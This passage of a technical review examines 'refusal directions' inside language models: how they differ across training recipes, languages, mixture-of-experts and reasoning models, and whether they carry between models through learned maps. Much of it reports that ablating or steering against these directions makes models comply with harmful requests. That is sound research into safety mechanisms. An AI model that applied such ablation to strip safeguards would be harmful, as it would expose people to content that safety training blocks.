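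Timing may explain part of the distance between Ra-SFT and the other recipes. At the end of a harmful prompt, an SFT model is about to refuse, while an Ra-SFT model is about to start reasoning. The Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen did reason first on these prompts. However, in the paper's examples the Llama version refuses a direct harmful request without visible reasoning, and its direction still differed from those of the other recipes, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

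Directions show where a model's activations differ, but they don't identify the components that produce a refusal. For that, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, swapped in the activation that one component had produced on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards compliance:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

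Here $L$ is the score of the most likely refusal token minus the score of the most likely compliance token. If $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 3 after the swap, the component's effect is 0.3. The effect is positive if the component promotes refusal and negative if it suppresses refusal.

The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The researchers tested individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, which were mostly late in the network.

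| Base model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | All tested components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

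Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Ra-SFT installs a distinct type of circuit (a set of components that together carry out a behaviour), largely independent of architecture. But the three Ra-SFT models resemble each other only loosely. Although a few MLPs dominate in each, the leading one supports refusal in Llama and works against it in Gemma and Qwen. Qwen also relies mainly on MLPs whatever the recipe. The table is stronger evidence that recipe and architecture both affect the circuit than that either one determines it.

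These rankings are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the order of the components stayed fairly stable in the Ra-SFT models, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93. In Gemma's SFT and ORPO models, the correlations were only 0.45 and 0.39, because many components have such similar effects that they easily swap places. A more serious limitation is that the paper reports only one trained model for each combination of recipe and base model. Two SFT runs that differ only in their random seed might also produce different circuits, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the difference the recipe explains.

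The nine models also differ in which requests they refuse. On 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, Gemma refused 36% after SFT, 32% after ORPO and under 1% after Ra-SFT. On harmful prompts, ORPO usually produced the safest model and SFT usually the least safe. Some of the internal differences could reflect these differences in behaviour. Qwen's Ra-SFT and ORPO versions are the closest match in behaviour, with similar results on two of the three safety test sets. Their refusal directions still differ clearly, and the most influential MLP pushes towards refusal in one and away from it in the other. This is the study's best evidence that similar behaviour can have different internal causes, but it comes from only one pair of models.

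Architecture had a clearer effect on the results of strengthening refusal. Adding the refusal direction to the Llama models sharply reduced their accuracy on general knowledge questions. The SFT version's accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's stayed between 53% and 55% even at twice the strength. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and general ability overlap in Llama and are separate in Gemma. Another possible reason is that activations differ in size between models, so a vector of the same nominal strength may alter one model much more than another.

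There is less evidence on DPO. Du and colleagues suggest that the DPO stage in Meta's Instruct version of Llama may have weakened its internal tendency to refuse, which would help explain why the base model's direction worked much better in the SFT version. The two versions also differ in their training data, so this explanation is a guess. According to Nguyen and colleagues, peer-reviewed work by Jain and colleagues (2024) found that SFT, DPO and unlearning all make only minimal changes to the MLP weights. If so, DPO probably leaves a model's coordinates unchanged, which would help a copied direction work, but this doesn't show how DPO affects the refusal direction itself. Adversarial training on activations could well change that direction more, since it targets activations directly, but the comparison of the three recipes doesn't cover it.

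### One model, many languages

Comparing languages inside one model removes several of these complications. All languages share the same weights and coordinates, so if a direction from one language fails in another, the cause can't be a difference in either. But the model's safety training carries over better to some languages than to others.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Ablating the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked nearly as well in the three models where they were tested. The directions of different languages were close to parallel at the layer and token position where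 a direction worked best.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 10% in English. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance to zero for most languages, but in Gemma it only reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. The researchers therefore limit their claim of universality to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses.

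Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using each as a source as well as a target (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with in each language.

| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
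|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction works everywhere and the Belarusian one nearly everywhere. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English. The figures in the Bashkir and Tajik columns are harder to read, because the model already complied with about nine in ten requests in those languages. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room for compliance each ablation used up:

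$$\frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, the Tajik direction has no effect on Tajik itself, but it uses up about 30% of the room in English and 63% in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction uses up 1% in English and about a quarter in Belarusian. "Weak and unreliable" would therefore be a fairer description than the paper's conclusion that directions from badly aligned languages fail on every target.

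The likely reason is the same one that makes a base model a poor source. If a model answers nearly all the harmful prompts, the difference in means mostly reflects subject matter and vocabulary. The extraction procedure drops harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, but in Bashkir and Tajik that probably leaves few good examples. The weights are the same across languages here, so the quality of the source direction must depend on something other than coordinates, most plausibly how well safety training took hold in that language.

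A refusal direction can transfer to a language in which the model rarely refuses harmful prompts. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages when something activates the refusal direction, but harmful prompts mostly fail to activate it. This explains why the English direction affects Tajik much more than the Tajik direction affects English.

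The languages with the weakest safety behaviour also have little training text, so these experiments can't distinguish a failure of safety training from poor understanding of the language. The model may just not understand Bashkir well enough to recognise a harmful request. Ivanova measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate in the activations with a silhouette score, where 1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05, which fits either explanation. But in Wang and colleagues' data, Llama separated Yoruba prompts better than German ones (0.32 against 0.22), although it refuses far more reliably in German. A better test would use a language the model knows well but in which it has had no safety training.

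Some of the failure may also come from using the wrong layer. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir direction is at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Even with identical weights, the best layer for one language can be a poor choice for another. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts, and Ivanova was least confident in the Bashkir translations.

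### Models with many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several smaller networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A router picks a few experts for each token, so two tokens in the same prompt can pass through different weights. The original refusal experiments used dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The ordinary method, applied to a whole layer, had a strong effect in all three. That makes sense because the experts add their output to a residual stream like a dense model's, so a direction can exist there regardless of which experts produced it.

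The researchers then tried to trace the direction to individual experts. They sent every token through each expert, computed a difference in means from that expert's output alone, and used it to steer the model. The best expert's direction had on average 78% of the effect of the whole-layer direction when they could choose among many layers, and 54% when they were limited to the same layer and token position as the whole-layer direction.

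These percentages are ratios of raw compliance rates and, unlike recovery, don't subtract the untouched model's rate. OLMoE already complied with many harmful requests, so with no system prompt, an intervention that did nothing would have scored about 71%. Recalculating from the published figures gives approximate recovery scores, averaged over three system prompt settings.

| Model | Best expert in any layer | Best expert in the direction's own layer |
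|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | −4% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 93% |

The overall averages drop to about 73% and 45%, but the models differ widely. In OLMoE, one expert in the right layer reproduces nearly all of the whole-layer direction's effect, while in Mixtral one expert reproduces none of it. The layer where refusal is easiest to read and change may contain a signal written by earlier layers or attention, in which case no expert in that layer is responsible for it. System prompts with instructions to behave safely widened the gap, especially in GPT-OSS and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusals learned in training and that attention brings in instructions from the prompt, but they didn't test attention separately.

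Other researchers have tried to find "safety experts" by counting which experts the router selects more often for harmful prompts. These counts were poor predictors of how well steering would work. Experts chosen this way worked significantly better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS. *RARE* (2026) offers a good explanation. It found that routing differed much less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than between different requests. Translation tasks, coding tasks and harmful requests each had their own routing pattern, and prompts altered to provoke a refusal kept the pattern of their task. Routing mostly depends on subject matter, so an expert selected often for harmful prompts may have little to do with refusing them.

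A direction in the residual stream is therefore a more promising candidate for transfer between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model than a finding about particular experts, which has no obvious counterpart in a dense model. Component patching is also harder in mixture-of-experts models. Nguyen and colleagues left them out of their study because an effect that seems to belong to a layer's MLP might come from one of many experts. They also excluded the newer Gemma-4-E4B, which feeds separate token embeddings into each layer. Token information can then reach a layer without passing through the residual stream, which interferes with the usual patching method.

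### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the prompt, so the end of the prompt is a natural place to look for refusal. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and refusal could be determined at any point in it.

To test whether the chain of thought affects refusal, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Fixing the chain made it much easier to predict whether a model would refuse in all four cases, and left almost no variation in GPT-OSS-20B. If the models had decided whether to refuse before reasoning, their answers would have varied about as much within a chain as between chains.

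The researchers then cut chains of thought short at successive sentences and let the model continue from each point. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. GPT-OSS-20B's training with deliberative alignment might explain the difference, but the model is also larger and has a mixture-of-experts architecture.

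Small differences in the wording of the first sentence led the distilled Llama model to refuse or comply, and the same sentences had broadly similar effects in a distilled Qwen model, which is itself a kind of transfer. The two have different base models, so there is no reason to expect their internal coordinates to match, but they were distilled from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both learned the association between wording and refusal from the teacher's text. Training on the same teacher's output might therefore give two models similar refusal behaviour without making a direction from one usable in the other, but nobody has tested this by applying a direction from one such model to another.

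Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied how the refusal direction and the chain of thought interact in the same distilled Llama model. Steering against refusal reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the researchers kept the original chain of thought. The effect was much larger when the model wrote a new chain under steering, and about half of it remained when they removed the steering but kept the new chain. Refusal in this model depends partly on activations and partly on text the model has already written, and a direction measured at one token captures only the dependence on activations.

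Steering also worked better when the researchers removed the chain of thought, which they take as evidence that the original chain was restoring refusal. But they don't report results for removing the chain without steering, so removing it may have made the model more compliant by itself. They also studied only one model, and its developer documents no safety training specific to it. A model trained to reason about safety policy might behave differently.

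These results make it hard to choose a token position when comparing models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried two versions of the refusal direction, one averaged over the tokens at the end of the prompt and the other over the whole chain of thought. They also contrasted prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, whereas the standard method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. A chat model's direction has a fairly clear counterpart at the end of a reasoning model's prompt, but whether the reasoning model will refuse may not be settled at that point. It may be closer to settled later in the chain of thought, but the chat model has no matching token there from which to transfer a direction.

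## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Models refuse requests that are harmful, but also requests for something they don't know or can't do, and these refusals could have separate causes inside the model. If they do, moving a single vector from one model to another will transfer some kinds of refusal but not others. Du et al., Shnaidman et al. and Armstrong et al. all measured transfer with harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, so their tests couldn't have detected this difference.

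### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six involve safety or content policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give, and two general sets of harmful requests. Two involve the limits of what a model is or can do, such as requests to transcribe a recording and questions that treat the model as a person. Another two involve requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous). Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 that don't.

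In the paper's results for Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.92. The direction for one of the general harmful sets has a cosine of only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests, and many pairs fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Chance can't explain these gaps, since directions from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. The directions form two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for inability and missing information.

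Some of this pattern may come from the datasets, with a shared source making some directions look more alike than they are. Most of the directions come from comparing prompts from one collection with benign prompts from another, WildGuardMix, so they also reflect differences in style between the collections. The direction for the general harmful set from WildGuardMix itself has cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 with the four directions for inability and missing information. The direction for the other general harmful set, which comes from the same collection as those four, has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with them.

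Topic is a less likely explanation, because every kind of refusal covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing but keep the topic. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had small effects or none.

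### How different directions can act as one control

Adding any of these directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts that call for a refusal and 100 that don't. At the strengths used for their main results, nearly every direction raised the refusal rate to about 90% or more on both sets. By itself, this is weak evidence that the directions work alike, because differences between them can't show up when the model refuses almost everything.

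Weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts that called for refusal and 66% of the benign ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person gave almost the same result, 100% and 66%, but at a strength of 60, where the crime direction made Gemma refuse everything. The directions require different strengths but produce similar combinations of justified and unjustified refusals. There is reason for some caution about the absolute figures, because at the weakest setting Gemma refused 20% to 29% of the benign prompts, well below the 50% that the researchers designed the test set to produce without steering.

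Distinct directions can have the same effect on whether a model refuses. Suppose, for example, that an activation has three coordinates, and only the first determines whether the model refuses. The second makes a refusal sound like a matter of safety, and the third like a matter of ability. A safety direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an ability direction of (0.4, 0, 0.92) have a cosine of 0.32, so they look quite different. Yet adding 10 units of the safety direction raises the first coordinate by 8, and so does adding 20 units of the ability direction.

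The choice of direction does change the reason the model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts it already refused, and the table shows the most common result and its share of the responses.

| Direction added | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Unsupported request | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
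| Incomplete request | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Ambiguous request | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
| Hate speech | Safety (72%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |

A direction transferred from another model could therefore reproduce the target model's refusal rate but produce a different kind of refusal. The table also shows that the same prompts can yield directions with different effects in different models, even without transfer.

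Ablation distinguishes between directions more sharply than addition does. In the three-coordinate example, if an activation lies along the first axis, ablating the safety direction removes 64% of it, while ablating the ability direction removes only 16%. Joad and colleagues ablated each of their eleven directions and tested the models on every kind of refusal. In Gemma, no single direction's ablation removed more than 14% of the refusals.

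They take this as evidence for several distinct directions, but the results don't fit that explanation well. Gemma's hate speech direction removed under 1% of refusals even within the safety and content policy group, which includes hate speech. The general harmful direction from WildGuardMix removed 2% of all refusals, while a direction from a different selection of its prompts removed 76%. The selection of prompts seems to matter at least as much as the kind of refusal.

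Joad and colleagues also argue that refusals share a common core, because a direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal removed 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models. But according to their appendix, these figures come from other sets of prompts. The 87%, for Qwen, comes from WildGuardMix alone, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five samples from a more selective mixture. The direction from the mixture of all eleven kinds removed on average 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. The steering results are better evidence for a common core than these ablations.

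### Refusals for lack of knowledge or evidence

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording of their prompts much more tightly. They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, the knowledge question asks how to find a fictional character's phone number, and the safety question asks how to find a named neighbour's. Two control questions ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the controls. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that the researchers had tuned further on both kinds of refusal.

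For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed the difference in means between the refused questions and their controls. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, far above the 0.13 to 0.31 in Joad and colleagues' Gemma results. Matched wording probably removes some irrelevant differences, but Son and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest cosine, and questions about fictional people are only one kind of unanswerable request.

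They then split each direction into a shared part, which lies midway between the two, and a residual at right angles to it. The shared parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the residuals 0.32 to 0.39, so they conclude that the shared part dominates. However, both lengths follow directly from the cosine $c$:

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{residual} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

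Even two directions at right angles would have shared parts of length 0.71, so the split adds no evidence beyond the cosine. The square of the cosine is a better guide to transfer. If a safety direction transferred perfectly to the target model, ablating it would remove between 49% and 63% of an activation along the knowledge direction.

Probes transferred much better from safety to knowledge than from knowledge to safety. A probe that Son and colleagues trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge questions, about the same as on safety questions. A probe trained on knowledge questions was about 95% accurate on those but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The same gap appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

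The researchers infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared refusal signal. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to recognise invented names, which would help it separate knowledge questions from their controls but would not help with safety questions.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals diverged most clearly in the last few layers. In those layers of the tuned Llama model, the part shared by the two refusal directions made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the directions made words such as "presently" more likely for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" more likely for safety refusals. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies a reason.

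In all three tuned models, removing the five attention heads that contributed most to the shared part of these signals weakened it more than removing random heads did. These heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but spread between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma. Removing ten heads tied to the residual for knowledge refusals mostly weakened that signal too, but in Gemma it strengthened the signal on safety questions. These tests measured activations, not whether the models still refused, so they don't establish that the heads cause refusals.

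A model may also be unable to answer a question because an image lacks the necessary evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested three multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the images provided. For each model, the researchers computed a direction from unanswerable questions that the model naturally refused and others that it tried to answer. Neither set of questions was harmful, so this direction can't simply represent harm.

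Adding the direction raised refusal rates by 1 to 15 percentage points across 21 combinations of model and instructions. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had no clear positive effect in the two sets of instructions where the researchers tried them. The models also answered all 704 requests to describe an image, so this steering was more selective than Joad and colleagues', though much weaker.

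Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited missing visual evidence, and most of the others gave no specific reason. The result shows that a direction can influence this kind of refusal too. The researchers didn't compare this direction with one from harmful requests, so it's unknown whether it has anything in common with the direction for safety refusals.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

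Even for safety refusals, a direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests could track harm, refusal or both, because models usually refuse the harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They used chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

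At each layer, they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, and then scored each exceptional case:

$$s = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

A positive score means that the activation $x$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests scored positive on average and refused harmless ones scored negative, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the tokens that the chat format adds after the request, the signs reversed and the activations grouped by refusal. Grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

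The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. To test them, they followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction still produced a no. Either direction could make the model refuse ordinary requests. A direction transferred from another model could therefore increase refusals by changing how the target model judges a request or by triggering the refusal itself, and counting refusals alone wouldn't show which had happened.

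Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma don't fit this well. Using a token near the end of the prompt, they computed a direction from harmless requests that the model refused and ones that it accepted. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one, which is computed from refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. If activations at that token grouped by refusal regardless of harm, the two directions should be much more similar. Gemma may work differently from the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, but the two studies also used different prompts and slightly different token positions.

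### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They accepted a direction only if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts it had refused without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

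They then looked for whole regions in which every direction passes. Starting with $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

except zero. These combinations form a cone. When $N$ is 2, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers found cones with several dimensions and conclude that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction.

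A cone of refusal directions doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation lies far enough along a single axis, and take two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to that axis. Adding a vector in either direction makes refusal more likely. Ablating either direction halves the activation's component along the axis, which may be enough to prevent a refusal. Both directions, and every direction between them, could then pass the tests even though the model uses only one axis. This explanation becomes less plausible as the cone gains dimensions, because ablating one of $N$ perpendicular directions placed evenly around the axis removes only $1/N$ of that component.

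Wollschläger and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions may not be independent, since ablating one can change what later layers compute along another. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one doesn't affect the others, and report finding several in the same model. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, but searching for any direction that changes refusal may turn up some that the model doesn't normally use to refuse.

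### Whether the number of directions differs between models

Researchers choose a cone's size, $N$, before they search, so a successful search shows that at least $N$ dimensions pass the tests but can't settle how many directions the model has. Comparing how one direction affects different kinds of refusal is more useful. Joad and colleagues computed a direction separately in each model from their second selection of WildGuardMix prompts. The table shows the share of refusals they removed by ablating it.

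| Model | Safety and content policy | Inability and missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 25% |
| Qwen-7B | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 53% |

On these figures, Gemma's two groups of refusals are far more separate than those of the other models. The difference is much smaller in another test from the same paper. After the researchers ablated a safety direction, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four categories of inability and missing information, compared with 11% to 49% for Llama and 15% to 47% for Qwen. They had chosen those prompts because Gemma refused them, so the other two models may not have refused all of them even before the ablation. The number of directions may well differ between models, but these results don't establish that it does.

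In these chat models, a single direction can control much of refusal but does not fully account for it. Adding one direction is enough to make a model refuse almost anything, and ablating one well-chosen direction removes most refusals of plainly harmful requests. However, the same ablation leaves many other refusals in place, and a model's judgement of harm can change separately from its decision to refuse. Triggering refusals is also a fairly easy test for a direction transferred from another model, since many different directions within one model can do that. Ablating the transferred direction and scoring each kind of refusal separately would better measure how much of the target model's refusal behaviour it captures.

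## Carrying a direction through a learned map

When two models have different axes, a researcher who can run both can learn a map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate the direction.

### Fitting the map and moving the direction

The researcher gives both models the same prompts. For each prompt $i$, they record an activation $x_i$ at a chosen layer of the source model and an activation $y_i$ at a chosen layer of the target. They then look for an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, such that $Wx_i + b$ is close to $y_i$. The two models' activations can differ in size. If the source's have 2,304 entries and the target's have 3,584, $W$ has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns.

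With few prompts, the data don't determine the map. Each entry of the target's activation depends on 2,304 weights, so infinitely many maps would fit 1,000 prompts perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large weights:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_i \lVert Wx_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. *PRISM* (2026) carries directions from smaller to larger models in the same family. It simplifies the regression further by fitting it only between the two models' leading principal components, the directions along which each model's activations vary most.

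The direction goes through $W$ without the offset. Write $\bar{x}_H$ and $\bar{x}_B$ for the source's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the researcher translates both averages and then subtracts, the offset cancels:

$$(W\bar{x}_H + b) - (W\bar{x}_B + b) = W(\bar{x}_H - \bar{x}_B) = W r_{\text{source}}.$$

Suppose the source's averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the target is the same network with every activation rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise and then shifted by (5, 5). The target's averages are then (4, 8) and (4, 6). A perfect map has a $W$ that makes the quarter turn and an offset of (5, 5). Multiplying the source's difference, (2, 0), by $W$ gives (0, 2), which is the target's difference. Adding the offset as well would give (5, 7), whose cosine with the target's difference is only 0.81.

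Published methods differ on whether to add the map's offset when carrying a vector. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, while the formula for a carried vector in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The offset is the same for every concept, so adding it makes the carried vectors for different concepts more alike. How much harm this does depends on the offset's size relative to the translated vector.

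The same algebra shows which of the map's errors matter. Let $e_i = y_i - (Wx_i + b)$ be the error on prompt $i$. If both models' directions come from the same prompts, then

$$r_{\text{target}} - W r_{\text{source}} = \bar{e}_H - \bar{e}_B .$$

An error that is the same on harmful and harmless prompts does not change the translated direction, however large it is. A much smaller error can ruin the translation if it comes mainly from missing the difference between the two sets of prompts. A map can therefore predict activations well on average and still fail to carry over the refusal direction, which is one reason the choice of prompts for fitting it matters so much.

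### Why a good map might exist

Nothing guarantees that two models' activations correspond closely enough for any affine map to work. Two hypotheses offer reasons to expect that they do.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the broader of them, holds that neural networks are converging on similar representations and that these are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. In the paper of the same name, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. Under the test described in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), two models are aligned if they place similar data points close together. If an image model puts photographs of cats near photographs of dogs, a matching language model should put their captions near each other too. The comparison needs no map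 and doesn't depend on how either model's axes are oriented.

Critics dispute how much convergence this test has found. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), a model's performance correlates with its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites an objection from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the apparent alignment may come from a growing number of possible chance correlations. It also argues that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. For instance, a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones might represent harm, or it might represent "harm or violent vocabulary", and two models could arrange the prompts the same way in either case.

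A more basic limitation for refusal is that similarity scores are computed without intervening on the models. Two models could arrange prompts identically even if only one used that arrangement to decide whether to refuse. A map between them would then be accurate, but the refusal direction translated into the other model would do nothing. Neighbour lists also depend mostly on whatever makes prompts differ most, such as topic, so two models could score as highly similar even if they treated refusal quite differently.

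High cosine similarity between translated directions can also mislead. An informal research note, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, took directions separating unsafe from safe prompts in two groups of models and mapped each group's directions into the space of one of its members. It then computed the single direction that best fitted each group. The translated directions had an average cosine of about 0.72 with their group's shared direction, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems because the shared direction was fitted to those same vectors. Even four mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average.

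The note measured how well the shared direction separated prompts by AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. For Llama-2-13B, AUROC fell from 0.85 with its own direction to 0.23 with the shared one, despite high cosine similarity. The note attributes the drop to differences in safety training. But if the cosine is positive, the unsafe prompts used to compute the direction must still score higher on average than the safe ones after a linear map, so an AUROC far below 0.5 suggests either a mismatch between the two measurements or a mistake.

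The Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis makes a narrower claim that bears more directly on steering. Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map connects two models' activations at some pair of layers if the models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data. They reason that both models learn features from one universal set, and that each stores a linear projection of those features in its own, smaller space. The map would recover the universal features from the source model's activations and project them into the target's space.

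A learned map can recover only information that the source model stores. If the source stores two of three independent features and the target stores all three, no map can supply the missing one. This is a particular concern when the source is the smaller model, so the hypothesis is limited to an approximate match. It also does not cover transfer between Llama and Qwen, which have different tokenizers and training data. Bello and colleagues list transfer between model families as an open problem.

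As evidence for the universal features, they use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They took dictionaries of 16,384 feature vectors each from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and fitted a linear map from the larger model's dictionary to the smaller one's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they consider small. If every feature vector has length one, as is usual for these dictionaries, the whole matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. Fitting unrelated random vectors of the same length would leave an error of about

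$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3584}{16384}} \approx 113,$$

so the fit is about as good as chance. The random matrices in their own comparison gave much larger errors, but the paper doesn't say that they had the same scale, and the error grows with the scale. A poor fit is no surprise, because the features in separately trained dictionaries come in no common order. It leaves the hypothesis resting on the steering experiments.

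### Stitching two models together

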